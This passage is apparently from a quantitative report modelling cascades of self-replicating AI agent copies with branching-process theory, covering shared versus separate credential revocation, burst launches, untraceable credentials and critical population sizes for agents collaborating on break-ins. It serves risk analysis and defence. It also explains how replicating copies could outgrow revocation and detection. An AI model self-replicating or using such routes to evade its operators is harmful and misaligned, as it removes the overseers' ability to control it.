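A draw that can come arbitrarily close to one gives a much heavier tail. Suppose $m$ can take any value between 0.8 and 1, with a probability density proportional to the gap $1-m$, so that values close to one are rare. The expected size is again 10, and the average of $m$ is only 0.867. But averaging the Borel distribution over these values gives, for large $x$,

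$$P(\text{size} > x) \approx 13\,x^{-3/2},$$

or about 1 in 75,000 for 10,000 copies. Each value of $m$ has a light tail with a cut-off size near $2/(1-m)^2$, but the cut-offs have no upper limit, and their average is a power law. *Crossover Behaviour In Driven Cascades* (2013) also averages over the values of a spread parameter at which cascades occur. In that model the large cascades that occur near the critical value push the parameter back down. A software flaw that nobody has noticed has no such correction.

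### Conditions that persist for a while

Most real conditions last longer than one generation but not forever. Cadotte gives a small example in which the order of good and bad conditions decides the outcome. A population starts at an abundance of 1, and an evaluator wants to know whether it will reach 3 within two generations. Without shocks, each generation multiplies the abundance by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1. A high shock doubles this factor, a low shock halves it, and each has a probability of 1/2 in every generation.

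The population can reach at most 2.2 in the first generation, and one high and one low shock leave it at 1.21 or less after two generations. It passes 3 by then only if both shocks are high. The probability of this is 1/2 if the first shock persists, 1/4 if the shocks are independent, and 0 if they alternate. The odds of each shock in each generation are the same in all three cases, so those odds alone are not enough to tell the cases apart.

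The effect is larger over many generations. Let $m$ be 0.5 or 1.3 as before, and let each generation keep the previous generation's value with probability $s$ and otherwise switch to the other. For any $s$ below one, each value occurs in half of the generations in the long run, so every cascade still dies out. The fair-game argument of the previous section extends to this case if the two values of $m$ carry separate weights, and it gives the tail exponent $\kappa$. The exponent is 2.2 with fresh draws, where $s = 0.5$, and falls to 1.5 at $s = 0.6$. At $s = 0.7$ it reaches 1 and the expected cascade size is infinite, even though $m$ averages 0.9 in every generation.

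At $s = 0.9$, a good or bad period lasts ten generations on average and the exponent is 0.26, so a cascade ten times as large is only about 1.8 times as rare. The guarantee that the cascade eventually dies out is then of little practical use. If good and bad generations strictly alternate, the power law disappears, because each pair multiplies the expected population by 0.65.

### One revocation for every copy

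A shared credential can also end a cascade. Suppose all the copies run through one cloud account. Each copy starts new ones at an average rate $r$, and no copy fails on its own. The provider closes the account at a random time, with a constant rate $\lambda$ that doesn't depend on how many copies are running, and this stops them all.

With $n$ copies running, new copies appear at a total rate of $rn$. The chance that the next copy appears before the revocation is therefore $rn/(rn+\lambda)$. For the cascade to exceed $n$ copies, a new copy has to come first with one copy running, then with two, and so on up to $n$. Multiplying these chances gives

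$$P(\text{size} > n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{rj}{rj+\lambda} = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{j}{j+\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\lambda}{r}.$$

At each step the chance that the revocation comes first is about $\rho/j$, which shrinks as the cascade grows. For large $n$ the product is close to

$$\Gamma(\rho+1)\,n^{-\rho},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The tail is a power law with exponent $\lambda/r$.

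A rougher argument shows why. After time $t$ the cascade has about $e^{rt}$ copies, so it reaches $x$ copies at about time $\ln x / r$. The chance of no revocation by then is $e^{-\lambda \ln x / r} = x^{-\lambda/r}$. The time before revocation has a light tail, but exponential growth turns a modest extra delay into a much larger cascade.

Baur and Bertoin (2020), in *On a two-parameter Yule-Simon distribution*, derive the same law by averaging the size of a growing population over an exponentially distributed stopping time. Herbert Simon introduced this distribution in 1955, and it is named after him and Udny Yule, who had studied the growth of biological genera. In a related mechanism, economists combine proportional random growth with exponentially distributed ages to model quantities such as the sizes of cities and firms. *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by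 Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) attributes this mechanism to Reed.

There is also a version in discrete steps. *On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19* (2020) multiplies each county's case count by a random factor $G$ each day and observes it after a random number of days, with a probability $p$ of stopping on any given day. The resulting power-law exponent $\zeta$ solves

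$$(1-p)\,E[G^{\zeta}] = 1.$$

This is the equation for $\kappa$ with $m$ equal to zero in the generation when the revocation happens. A constant risk of revocation is therefore a changing environment in which generations are good until one ends the cascade. If every copy starts two others in each generation, and the provider has a 55% chance of closing the account in each generation, the mean spread is 0.9 and the exponent is 1.15.

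### The same removal rate, shared or separate

Suppose instead that each copy has its own credential, and the provider revokes each one at rate $\lambda$, independently of the others. With $r = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, a copy on average runs for one unit of time and starts 0.9 new copies, whether revocation is shared or separate. In both cases, the expected number of copies running at time $t$ is $e^{(r-\lambda)t}$, and the expected cascade size is $\lambda/(\lambda-r) = 10$.

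In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) model the growth of a population of AI agents with an equation that tracks only expected numbers. They assume that the population loses a constant fraction of its members in each interval, for instance because credentials expire or operators revoke permissions. Such an equation can't distinguish a tenth of the agents losing access from a one-in-ten chance that all of them do, because the expected loss is the same.

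The tails are very different. With separate removal, the general size formula gives an exponential decay rate of

$$-\ln\frac{4r\lambda}{(r+\lambda)^2} = 0.00277,$$

which corresponds to a cut-off size of about 360. (It exceeds the 187 of the running example because random lifetimes make the number of offspring more variable.)

| Cascade size | Chance of exceeding it with one revocation for all copies | Chance of exceeding it with separate removal |
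|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 in 100,000 | $9 \times 10^{-17}$ |
| 100,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | $10^{-126}$ |

A shared revocation makes cascades of more than 10 or 100 copies less common than separate revocations do. The effect reverses somewhere between 100 and 1,000 copies, and a cascade of more than 10,000 is about 400 billion times more likely when the revocation is shared. Its probability is then within a factor of 30 of 1 in 1,000, the maximum for any process with an expected cascade size of 10.

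The cascade exceeds 10,000 copies only if revocation takes about ten times the average time. If copies were removed separately, thousands of them would together have to do better than average to reach that size.

Past experience is a poor guide to such a tail. The variance of the Yule–Simon distribution is finite only when $\rho$ exceeds 2, according to *Noise reinforcement for Lévy processes* (2018), and here $\rho$ is 1.11. Cascades of more than 10,000 copies account for about 38% of the expected size, although only 4 in 100,000 cascades grow that large. An operator who recorded a thousand cascades would have a 96% chance of seeing none that large, and would typically measure an average size of about 6 instead of the expected 10.

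### What a single point of revocation is worth

The table assumes that separate removal is fast enough to make the cascade decline, so it doesn't establish that defenders should avoid shared credentials in general. If copies reproduce twice as fast, with $r = 1.8$ and $\lambda$ still at 1, then in 44% of cases separate removal fails and the cascade grows until it runs out of machines. One shared revocation still ends every cascade, and only about 1 in 190 exceeds 10,000 copies first. The expected size is infinite in both cases, but few defenders would prefer separate removal.

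With $r = 0.9$, doubling the shared credential's revocation rate to 2 doubles the exponent and cuts the chance of exceeding 10,000 copies from 4 in 100,000 to about 3 in a billion. Closing one account promptly may also be easier than finding thousands of copies one by one, so assuming equal removal rates probably understates the practical advantage of a shared credential.

The drawback is that everything depends on one delay. If the person responsible is away or the alert goes to an abandoned mailbox, there are no shorter delays to offset the long one. Revocation rates are also likely to differ between credentials. Suppose 1% of credentials are not watched closely and have a revocation rate of 0.1 instead of 1. A cascade that uses one of them has about a 34% chance of exceeding 10,000 copies, which raises the overall chance from 4 in 100,000 to about 1 in 300. As with the rare flaw, these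 few cascades account for almost the entire tail.

The power law also holds only if the copies would multiply without limit when nobody revoked the credential. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* criticizes Yule's model of genera for ignoring the extinction of species, and the calculation above similarly ignores copies that crash or run out of money. In Baur and Bertoin's more general model, each individual reproduces at a rate that starts at one and decays with age at rate $\theta$, so it would leave $1/\theta$ offspring on average if nothing stopped the population.

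For $\theta$ below one, the population can grow indefinitely without the stop, and the tail exponent is $\rho/(1-\theta)$, where $\rho$ is the rate of the stop. With $\rho = 1$ and $\theta = 0.5$, the exponent is 2, compared with 1 at $\theta = 0$. At $\theta$ exactly one, the logarithm of the tail probability falls roughly like the cube root of the size. For $\theta$ above one, the population would die out even without the stop, and the tail is light, falling at the same exponential rate as the Borel distribution with $m = 1/\theta$. Therefore, if the copies' own failures keep the mean spread below one, adding a shared revocation can only shrink the cascade.

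### When revocation speeds up as the cascade grows

A constant revocation rate means that the provider notices 10,000 copies no sooner than it notices one. Crawley and Tanaka mention a higher detection risk for larger populations as a natural extension of their model. This extension changes the shape of the tail when the revocation is shared.

Suppose the provider detects each copy at rate $\delta$, and the first detection closes the account. With $n$ copies running, both new copies and the revocation now come at rates proportional to $n$. The chance that a new copy comes first is $r/(r+\delta)$ at every size, and so

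$$P(\text{size} > n) = \left(\frac{r}{r+\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

This is a geometric distribution, which has a light tail. With $r = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the expected size is again 10. About 35% of cascades exceed 10 copies, but only 3 in 100,000 exceed 100, and the chance of exceeding 1,000 is about $10^{-46}$. If any copy can trigger the revocation, shared fate therefore makes the tail far lighter than separate removal does.

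Bertoin (2022), in *A model for an epidemic with contact tracing and cluster isolation*, obtains this distribution for clusters of infected people whom health authorities isolate together as soon as they detect one member. The result also holds when people can stop being infectious before they are detected. Trapman and Bootsma (2008), in *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory*, show that in a large population the number of people infectious at the first detection is geometric for any distribution of infectious periods, provided that each infectious person infects others and is detected at constant rates. They also point out that only one parameter can be estimated from this number. An operator who recorded how many copies were running at each discovery therefore could not distinguish fast spread with quick detection from slow spread with slow detection.

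Detection that improves more slowly with size also removes the power law. If the revocation rate is $\lambda\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ copies, the tail falls roughly like $e^{-2(\lambda/r)\sqrt{n}}$, which is slower than exponential but faster than any power law.

If the revocation rate rises only to some maximum, the tail beyond that point is again a power law, but with a larger exponent. With $r = 0.9$ and a revocation rate that jumps from 1 to 10 once 500 copies are running, the exponent rises from 1.1 to 11, and the chance of exceeding 10,000 copies falls from 4 in 100,000 to about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. When revocation is this fast, it matters little in practice whether the tail is a power law or light.

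These calculations assume that revocation immediately follows detection. A fixed delay $d$ multiplies the cascade's size by about $e^{rd}$, so at $r = 0.9$ a delay of 5 time units makes it about 90 times larger but leaves the tail light. If the delay is random and ends at a constant rate $\nu$, the power law returns with exponent $\nu/r$. Automatic alerts that become more likely as the cascade grows are therefore not enough if a person must approve the revocation and approval is no faster for large cascades than for small ones.

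Some copies may also move to credentials that the provider can't link to the first account. Bertoin's model includes infections that contact tracing misses, each of which starts a new cluster. The epidemic is certain to end only if the rate of untraceable infections per person is no greater than the detection rate. If each copy starts 0.9 others per unit of time and the detection rate is 0.1, the cascade may never end once more than one new copy in nine is untraceable. Bertoin finds that the rate of traceable infections doesn't affect this threshold, because a faster-growing cluster has more members who can start new clusters but also more who can trigger its isolation.

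Bertoin shows that while such an epidemic is growing, the clusters that health authorities have already isolated are smaller than a typical cluster will be when it is isolated. Many clusters are recent, and the only recent ones that have been isolated are those detected early, while they were still small. An operator who judged an escaping cascade by the accounts already closed would therefore underestimate how large the remaining groups of copies will become before their accounts are closed.

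## Theory: copies launched in bursts

A burst started by one parent links the outcomes of only that parent's copies, whereas the previous two sections covered conditions shared by a whole generation or a whole cascade. Different parents still succeed or fail independently, so the general size formula holds and only the offspring distribution changes.

Its average stays the same. Suppose a parent makes $N$ attempts to start a copy, each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and any two attempts have correlation $\rho$. The mean spread is $m = Np$ whatever the correlation, but the variance of the number of new copies is

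$$\sigma^2 = Np(1-p)\,\bigl[1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With 100 attempts and $p = 0.009$, the mean spread is 0.9. The variance is 0.89 if the attempts are independent and 89 if they all succeed or fail together. Even a weak correlation has a large effect, because 100 attempts form 4,950 pairs. A correlation of 0.09 between attempts makes the variance about ten times as large as it is when they are independent.

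### Variance and the cut-off size

The general size formula shows what this does to the tail. A cascade of $n$ copies needs about $(1-m)n$ more new copies than expected. If $m$ is close to one and $n$ is large, the total is roughly normal with variance $\sigma^2 n$, and the chance of such an excess is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{[(1-m)n]^2}{2\sigma^2 n}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-m)^2\,n}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

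Including the factor $1/n$ from the size formula and the height of the normal curve gives

$$P(T = n) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\; n^{-3/2}\; e^{-n/n_c}, \qquad n_c = \frac{2\sigma^2}{(1-m)^2}.$$

The cut-off size $n_c$ is therefore proportional to the variance. Garcia-Millan, Pausch and colleagues (2018), in *Field-theoretic approach to the universality of branching processes*, derive the same law for a process in which individuals reproduce at random times. (Their cut-off contains the average of $\kappa(\kappa-1)$, where $\kappa$ is the number of offspring, and this equals $\sigma^2$ at $m=1$.) They conclude that, close to the threshold, only the first two moments of the offspring distribution determine how large cascades get. Their simulations with two very different distributions agree with this. The derivation assumes that all moments are finite.

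The standard deviation $\sigma$ also appears in the denominator of the first factor. Raising the variance makes cascades well below the cut-off rarer and moves the cut-off to a larger size, but the expected size stays at $1/(1-m)$.

### Three cases with a mean spread of 0.9

Poisson offspring have a variance of 0.9, so the rule gives a cut-off of 180. The exact value is 187.

Epidemiologists often model uneven spreading with the negative binomial distribution. *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* explains that this distribution arises when each individual has its own rate of spread, drawn from a gamma distribution with average $m$, and infects a Poisson number of others at that rate. The dispersion parameter $k$ describes how equal the rates are. For very large $k$, everyone has nearly the same rate and the distribution is close to Poisson, while $k = 1$ gives a geometric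 distribution. When $k$ is far below one, most individuals infect nobody and a few infect many. For AI copies, the rate might depend on what access a parent has. All of the parent's attempts would depend on that access, so they would tend to succeed or fail together.

The variance of this distribution is $m + m^2/k$. The second case uses $k = 0.1$, about the value that *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* reports for COVID-19. With $m = 0.9$, the variance is 9. About 79% of copies start no others, and the 10% that start three or more account for 84% of all new copies. The cut-off is about 1,900.

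In the third case, a parent starts 100 copies at once with probability 0.009 and otherwise starts none. The variance is 89 and the cut-off is about 18,000.

| | Poisson | Negative binomial, $k = 0.1$ | 100 copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring variance | 0.9 | 9 | 89 |
| Cut-off size | 187 | about 1,900 | about 18,000 |
| First copy starts no others | 41% | 79% | 99.1% |
| Chance of exceeding 10 | 17% | 7% | 0.9% |
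| Chance of exceeding 100 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Chance of exceeding 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 650 | 1 in 600 |
| Chance of exceeding 10,000 | $4 \times 10^{-28}$ | 1 in a million | 1 in 6,400 |

The expected cascade size is 10 in every column. Replacing Poisson offspring with bursts of 100 copies raises the chance of exceeding 10,000 copies by about 24 orders of magnitude, even though parents still replicate independently of one another.

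All three tails are still light. The third case is easier to analyze by counting bursts instead of copies. Each of the 100 copies in a burst has a 0.009 chance of starting another, so a burst leads to 0.9 further bursts on average, and the number is close to Poisson. After the first burst, the cascade is therefore an ordinary one in which each member counts as 100 copies. To reach 10,000 copies it needs 100 bursts when the expected number is 90, an excess of about one standard deviation. To reach 100,000 copies it needs 1,000 bursts when the expected number is 900, an excess of 3.3 standard deviations, the same as for 1,000 copies with Poisson offspring. The chance of exceeding 100,000 copies is about 1 in 12 million, and for a million copies it is around $10^{-30}$. Lucky and unlucky parents still offset one another, but this takes a hundred times as many copies, whereas under the shared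 conditions of the previous sections it may never happen.

### When burst sizes have a power-law tail

The tail is no longer light if bursts have no typical maximum size. Asmussen and Foss (2017), in *Regular Variation in a Fixed-Point Problem for Single- and Multiclass Branching Processes*, prove a general theorem that covers this case. For large $x$,

$$P(\text{size} > x) \approx \frac{P(\text{burst} > (1-m)x)}{1-m},$$

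where "burst" is the total number of copies that one parent starts. The theorem requires $m$ to be below one and the tail of the burst size to be "intermediate regularly varying". This means roughly that a slightly higher threshold makes exceeding it only slightly less likely, even for very large thresholds. Every power-law tail qualifies, and the cascade size then has a power-law tail with the same exponent.

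Asmussen and Foss explain the formula by a single large jump. One way to exceed $x$ is for the first copy to start a huge burst. Each member of the burst has $1/(1-m)$ descendants on average, counting itself, so a burst of $(1-m)x$ copies is enough. Otherwise the first copy starts only a few others, $m$ on average, and one of their cascades exceeds $x$ by itself. This gives

$$P(\text{size} > x) \approx P(\text{burst} > (1-m)x) + m\,P(\text{size} > x),$$

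and solving for the probability gives the theorem's formula.

Suppose 1 copy in 1,000 starts more than 10 others, 1 in 100,000 starts more than 100, 1 in 10 million starts more than 1,000, and the pattern continues. These bursts contribute only about 0.02 to a mean spread of 0.9. A cascade of more than 10,000 copies needs a burst of more than 1,000, so by the formula its probability is 10 times 1 in 10 million, or 1 in a million. The probability is about the same in the negative binomial case. For a cascade of more than 100,000 copies, the probability is 1 in 100 million with power-law bursts, but about $2 \times 10^{-28}$ in the negative binomial case.

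Large cascades of this kind usually contain one huge burst. *Limit theorems for conditioned non-generic Galton-Watson trees* (Kortchemski, 2012) describes large subcritical trees in which one member has a number of children comparable to the size of the whole tree. *On the maximal offspring in a subcritical branching process* (Stufler, 2019) shows that for power-law bursts with a finite mean, the largest burst in a cascade of $n$ copies is close to $(1-m)n$. At $m = 0.9$, a cascade of 10,000 copies almost always contains one burst of about 1,000, and every other burst is much smaller. The generation in which the huge burst happens follows a geometric distribution. The first copy launches it in one such cascade in ten, and on average it comes after nine generations. Nearly all the copies in the burst go on to start ordinary small cascades. As with a single extraordinary generation, an observer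 would see no earlier growth as a warning.

An operator or user can also launch many first copies at once. *Precise large deviations for the total population of heavy-tailed subcritical branching process* (Guo and Hong, 2024) studies a process in which new lineages keep arriving. Over $n$ generations, the chance that the total population exceeds its expected value by a very large amount $x$ is proportional to $n$ times the chance that a single burst is larger than $x$. The relevant bursts are batches of arrivals if these have the heavier tail, and otherwise the bursts that parents start.

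Real providers limit how many machines one account can have, so the power law must end somewhere. If no parent can start more than $B$ copies, the variance is at most $m(B-m)$, which it reaches when every parent starts either $B$ copies or none, as in the case with 100 copies. At $m = 0.9$, the cut-off size is then at most about $180B$, no matter how the attempts depend on one another. $B$ must cover every copy a parent starts over its lifetime, so if an agent can repeat a request for 100 machines fifty times with the same credential, $B$ is 5,000.

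### Fewer cascades get started

Bursts also make a cascade less likely to start. For a cascade to continue, at least one of the parent's attempts must succeed, and two attempts that succeed or fail together give it only one chance instead of two. In the table, 59% of first copies with Poisson offspring start at least one other copy, compared with 0.9% when copies start in bursts of 100.

The same happens above the threshold, as in Takashita's simulations. *An individual-based model for the Lenski experiment* (2015), a paper on bacterial evolution, cites a theorem that a process with $m$ slightly above one has a probability of about $2(m-1)/\sigma^2$ of avoiding extinction. Doubling the variance therefore halves the chance of unlimited growth. At $m = 1.1$, that chance is 17.6% for Poisson offspring, 1.7% for a negative binomial with $k = 0.1$, and 0.2% for bursts of 100.

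Epidemiologists have known this effect since at least the 1980s, when Kari Kuulasmaa proved that, for epidemics on a grid with a fixed chance of each transmission, an outbreak is most likely when an individual's transmissions are independent of one another. *Predicting the size and probability of epidemics in a population* (Miller, 2007) obtains a similar result for large random networks where people differ in how infectious and susceptible they are. An epidemic is most likely if everyone is equally infectious and least likely if infectiousness varies as much as possible.

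La (2017), in *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Systems*, finds the same pattern in failures that spread between coupled systems, such as a power grid and the communication network that monitors it. A failed component can bring down others in its own system and in the other one. If the average numbers of dependents are held fixed, widespread failure is less likely when the numbers vary more between components. It is also less likely when components with many dependents in one system tend to have many in the other. In La's numerical example, the chance of widespread failure falls from 4.1% to 3.5% with more variable numbers, and to 4.0% with a correlation of only 0.04 between a component's numbers of dependents in the two systems. La suspects that the correlation works by making a component's total number of dependents more variable.

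La assumes a process above the threshold, and Miller's results also concern epidemics that can grow. Where $m$ is below one, the variance affects how large a cascade gets before it dies out. *Bounding the Size and Probability of Epidemics on Networks* (2008) recommends preventing epidemics with measures that affect infectiousness unevenly, but below the threshold this advice can reverse. Suppose each copy would make a Poisson number of new copies with mean 1.8, and a defender can either halve every copy's success rate or completely stop a random half of the copies. Both measures reduce the mean to 0.9. If the defender stops half of the copies, fewer cascades get past the first copy, but a cascade of more than 1,000 copies is about 14 times as likely (1 in 7,000 instead of 1 in 100,000).

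Bursts also affect how an observer should interpret a large cascade. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, study chains of infection in diseases that spread too weakly to cause an epidemic. When they estimate $k$ from monkeypox data instead of fixing it in advance, their model predicts more isolated cases and more large chains, but fewer chains of intermediate size. They warn that someone who underestimates how unevenly a disease spreads from case to case will too often conclude that a large chain shows a change in the disease. For AI copies with $m = 0.9$, an operator who assumed Poisson offspring would expect 1 cascade in 1,000 to exceed 370 copies. With $k = 0.1$, about 1 in 200 would exceed that size without any change in the mean spread.

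Bursts make the mean spread harder to measure. Estimating it with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 360 copies for Poisson offspring, 3,600 for the negative binomial case and 36,000 for bursts of 100. With bursts of 100, an operator who observed 100 copies would have a 40% chance of seeing no replication.

At a fixed mean spread $m$, making bursts larger eventually makes very large cascades less frequent. If every parent starts either $B$ copies or none and $m$ is 0.9, the chance that a cascade exceeds 10,000 copies peaks at about 1 in 5,000, when $B$ is several hundred. With bursts of 10,000, the chance falls to 1 in 11,000, because a parent can start a burst only 9 times in 100,000 to keep the mean at 0.9. But if the first copy does start a burst of that size, the expected cascade size is about 100,000.

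## Theory: copies that pass on what they find

A cascade can also make its copies' chances of replicating depend on each other. If one copy finds a working credential or a way into a type of server and passes it on, every other copy becomes more likely to replicate. The shared conditions in the previous sections, such as a price cut or an unpatched flaw, came from outside the cascade and are no more likely with ten thousand copies running than with ten. But discoveries come faster when more copies are searching, so the mean spread depends on the number of copies running. It can be below one for an isolated copy and above one for a large group.

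### Two lineages that decline alone and grow together

Cadotte works through an example with two lineages, which are groups of agents linked by descent. One lineage might supply credentials that the other needs, while the other supplies computing capacity. Agents only have descendants of their own lineage. If the partner lineage has abundance $x$, each generation multiplies a lineage by

$$m(x) = 0.75 + 0.75\,\frac{x}{1+x}.$$

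Without a partner, $x$ is zero and the lineage loses a quarter of its members each generation. Starting from an abundance of 1, it falls to $0.75^{15} \approx 0.013$ by generation 15. If both lineages start at 1, the multiplier is 1.125 at first and rises toward 1.5 as they grow. Their combined abundance goes from 2 to 4.5 after five generations, 19 after ten and 128 after fifteen.

A lineage grows when its multiplier exceeds one, which requires

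$$0.75\,\frac{x}{1+x} > 0.25, \quad\text{or}\quad 3x > 1+x, \quad\text{or}\quad x > 0.5.$$

Small differences near this threshold have large effects. When both lineages start at 0.49, their total is 0.19 after thirty generations. At 0.50 it stays at 1, and at 0.51 it reaches 7.7. If the lineages start unequal, their starting total doesn't determine the outcome. Starting abundances of 2 and 0.10 lead to near-extinction by generation 60, but 1 and 0.25, a smaller total, lead to a combined abundance of about 350,000. In the second case the total shrinks for the first seven generations, so an evaluator who stopped watching then would have recorded a decline.

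Cadotte also simulated individual agents, counting 256 agents as one unit of abundance. Over 12 generations, a lineage that started alone with 256 agents fell to about 8 on average and grew in none of 32 runs. When two lineages could help each other, each averaged about 5,000 agents at the end, and both grew in all 32 runs. When both were present but the help was switched off, neither grew. The simulation shows that the effect survives random births, but each lineage started with twice the threshold of 128 agents, so it doesn't show how often a cascade that starts with one copy would reach that threshold.

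### The Allee effect

Ecologists say a population has an Allee effect, named after Warder Clyde Allee, when it grows more slowly per head at low numbers. In 1932 he and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (2010) lists other causes, including the difficulty of finding mates and greater vulnerability to predators. The effect is weak if a small population still grows, but more slowly, and strong if a population below some critical size shrinks. Cadotte's lineages have a strong Allee effect.

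Real populations also have a limit on their size. *Quasi-stationary distributions and sharp metastable asymptotics for birth–death processes* (2026) studies a random population with both a critical size and a carrying capacity, the larger size at which growth stops. A population that passes the critical size tends to settle near the carrying capacity and can stay there for a long time before dying out by chance. According to *Stochastic models of population extinction*, the time to extinction depends mainly on how long random fluctuations take to reduce the population from the carrying capacity to the critical size. A defender can therefore end such a cascade without removing every copy, if a single intervention brings the number of copies below the critical size.

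### A threshold for collaborating agents

Crawley and Tanaka derive a critical size for AI agents that work together to break into computers. In their model, $N$ agents make one joint attempt in each time interval. The attempt succeeds with probability $p(N)$, and a success adds $\kappa N$ agents on average. The group also loses a fraction $\mu$ of its agents in each interval. The expected population grows if $\kappa p(N)$ exceeds $\mu$, that is, if $p(N)$ exceeds $p_{\text{crit}} = \mu/\kappa$. If the agents worked separately, the chance of success would not depend on $N$ and there would be no critical size.

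The formula for $p(N)$ comes from treating a break-in as a search through a tree of possible actions. Each further level of the tree multiplies the work by a constant factor, and Crawley and Tanaka assume that it also removes a constant fraction of the remaining failures. If $N$ agents do $N$ times the work of one, the chance of failure falls as a power of $N$:

$$1 - p(N) = (1-p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}.$$

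Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate that an evaluator measured with $N_{\text{ref}}$ agents, and $\beta$ describes how much additional agents help. Setting $p(N)$ equal to $p_{\text{crit}}$ gives an equation for the critical size $N_{\text{crit}}$:

$$\left(\frac{N_{\text{crit}}}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta} = \frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{crit}}}.$$

In their worked example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%, but growth requires 20%. With $\beta = 0.035$, each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by only a relative 2.4%. It takes almost five doublings to bring that chance from 90% to 80%, so the critical size is about 463 agents. A population of 500 of these agents would therefore be expected to grow, even though the laboratory would have found a declining population in its test of 16.

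The number 463 is an illustration, because the 10% and 20% are not measurements. If growth required a success rate of 15%, the critical size would be 82, and at 25% it would be about 2,900. For $\beta$, Crawley and Tanaka compare the model with OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol with 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a benchmark that asks agents to exploit known software flaws, the fitted values range from 0.025 to 0.069, which would put the critical size from about 1,800 down to 88. Each fit uses three data points, and the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can add others to their population. Crawley and Tanaka call the fits a consistency check and don't claim that current agents are near a threshold.

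The equation also follows only the expected population. A joint attempt succeeds or fails for all the agents together, so typical growth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier, as in the theory of changing environments. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$, the population is multiplied by 1.8 after a success and by 0.8 after a failure. At a success rate of 20%, the average multiplier is one, but the average logarithm is negative and a typical population shrinks. Typical growth requires a success rate of about 27.5%, which the agents in the worked case reach only at a population of about 7,800. With smaller steps, $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.02$, the required population is about 600.

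### What a threshold does to the tail

Suppose each copy stops at rate 1 and starts new copies at rate 0.9 while fewer than $L$ copies are running. Once $L$ or more are running, enough discoveries circulate to raise the rate to 1.1. With $n$ copies running and a mean spread of $m(n)$, the odds that the next event is a new copy and not a loss are $m(n)$ to 1. A standard result for random walks then gives the chance that a cascade from one copy never dies out:

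$$P(\text{no extinction}) = \left[\,1 + \sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\,\prod_{i=1}^{j}\frac{1}{m(i)}\,\right]^{-1}.$$

| Copies running at which $m$ rises from 0.9 to 1.1 | Chance that the cascade never dies out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 140 |
| 50 | 1 in 3,500 |
| 100 | 1 in 680,000 |
| 463 | $4 \times 10^{-23}$ |
| never | 0 |

If $m$ stays at 0.9, the chance that a cascade exceeds 10,000 copies is $9 \times 10^{-17}$, as in the earlier comparison of shared and separate revocation. With a threshold at 50 copies, almost all cascades still stay small and die out. But a few reach 50 by chance, and about half of those continue to grow, so the chance of exceeding a given size levels off at 1 in 3,500 until machines run out.

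A mean spread of 0.9 measured on isolated copies therefore puts no bound on the tail, even if the measurement is accurate, because it applies only to copies with few others around them. (Including the copies in a growing cascade would bring the average above one, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of dependence at a fixed mean spread.) Observing whole cascades might not help much either. With the threshold at 50, there would be a 75% chance that none of a thousand observed cascades escaped.

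Where the threshold lies matters more than whether it exists. Moving it from 50 copies to 100 makes escape about 200 times rarer. At 463, it is practically impossible for a single copy to multiply past the threshold by chance, so the danger comes from starting above it. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published multi-agent results on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16. They recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled environments and re-estimating the critical size for each new model.

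A population is more likely to grow large by chance when its agents succeed or fail together. In the worked case with $\kappa = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$, 16 agents grow past 463 if six joint attempts in a row succeed, which has a probability of about 1 in 125,000. If the agents had the same mean spread at each population size but added others independently, the probability of passing 463 would be below $10^{-28}$. Passing 463 wouldn't secure continued growth, because a population in this example still typically shrinks if it is below about 7,800.

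### Methods that pass from parent to descendant

A copy can make a discovery matter by leaving notes for its own descendants, even if the discovery never reaches the whole population. Cadotte describes tests by the AI company Anthropic in which successors inherited and revised their parents' working notes, and performance improved over generations. The Straits Times, in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026), reported that the tests in which models completed the whole replication process were simplified and left out some security steps.

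*Reinforced Galton-Watson processes I* (2023) analyses a simple form of such inheritance. With probability $q$, an individual has the same number of children as one of its ancestors, and otherwise it draws a fresh number. If $k^*$ is the largest possible number of children and $qk^*$ is at least one, the population has a positive chance of surviving forever, even if the fresh draws average less than one child.

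For example, suppose a fresh draw gives five new copies with probability 0.18 and none otherwise, which averages 0.9, and let $q$ be 0.2. Every copy after the first has a parent that started five copies, so its own chance of starting five is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.18 = 0.344$, and its mean spread is 1.72. About 14% of these cascades never die out. An operator who measured only first copies would find a mean spread of 0.9.

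*Reinforced Galton-Watson processes II* (2023) adds that survival is always possible if the number of children has no upper limit, as with Poisson offspring. This may not matter in practice. With $q = 0.01$ and a Poisson mean of 0.9, the argument relies on a copy starting at least 100 others, which has a probability below $10^{-160}$.

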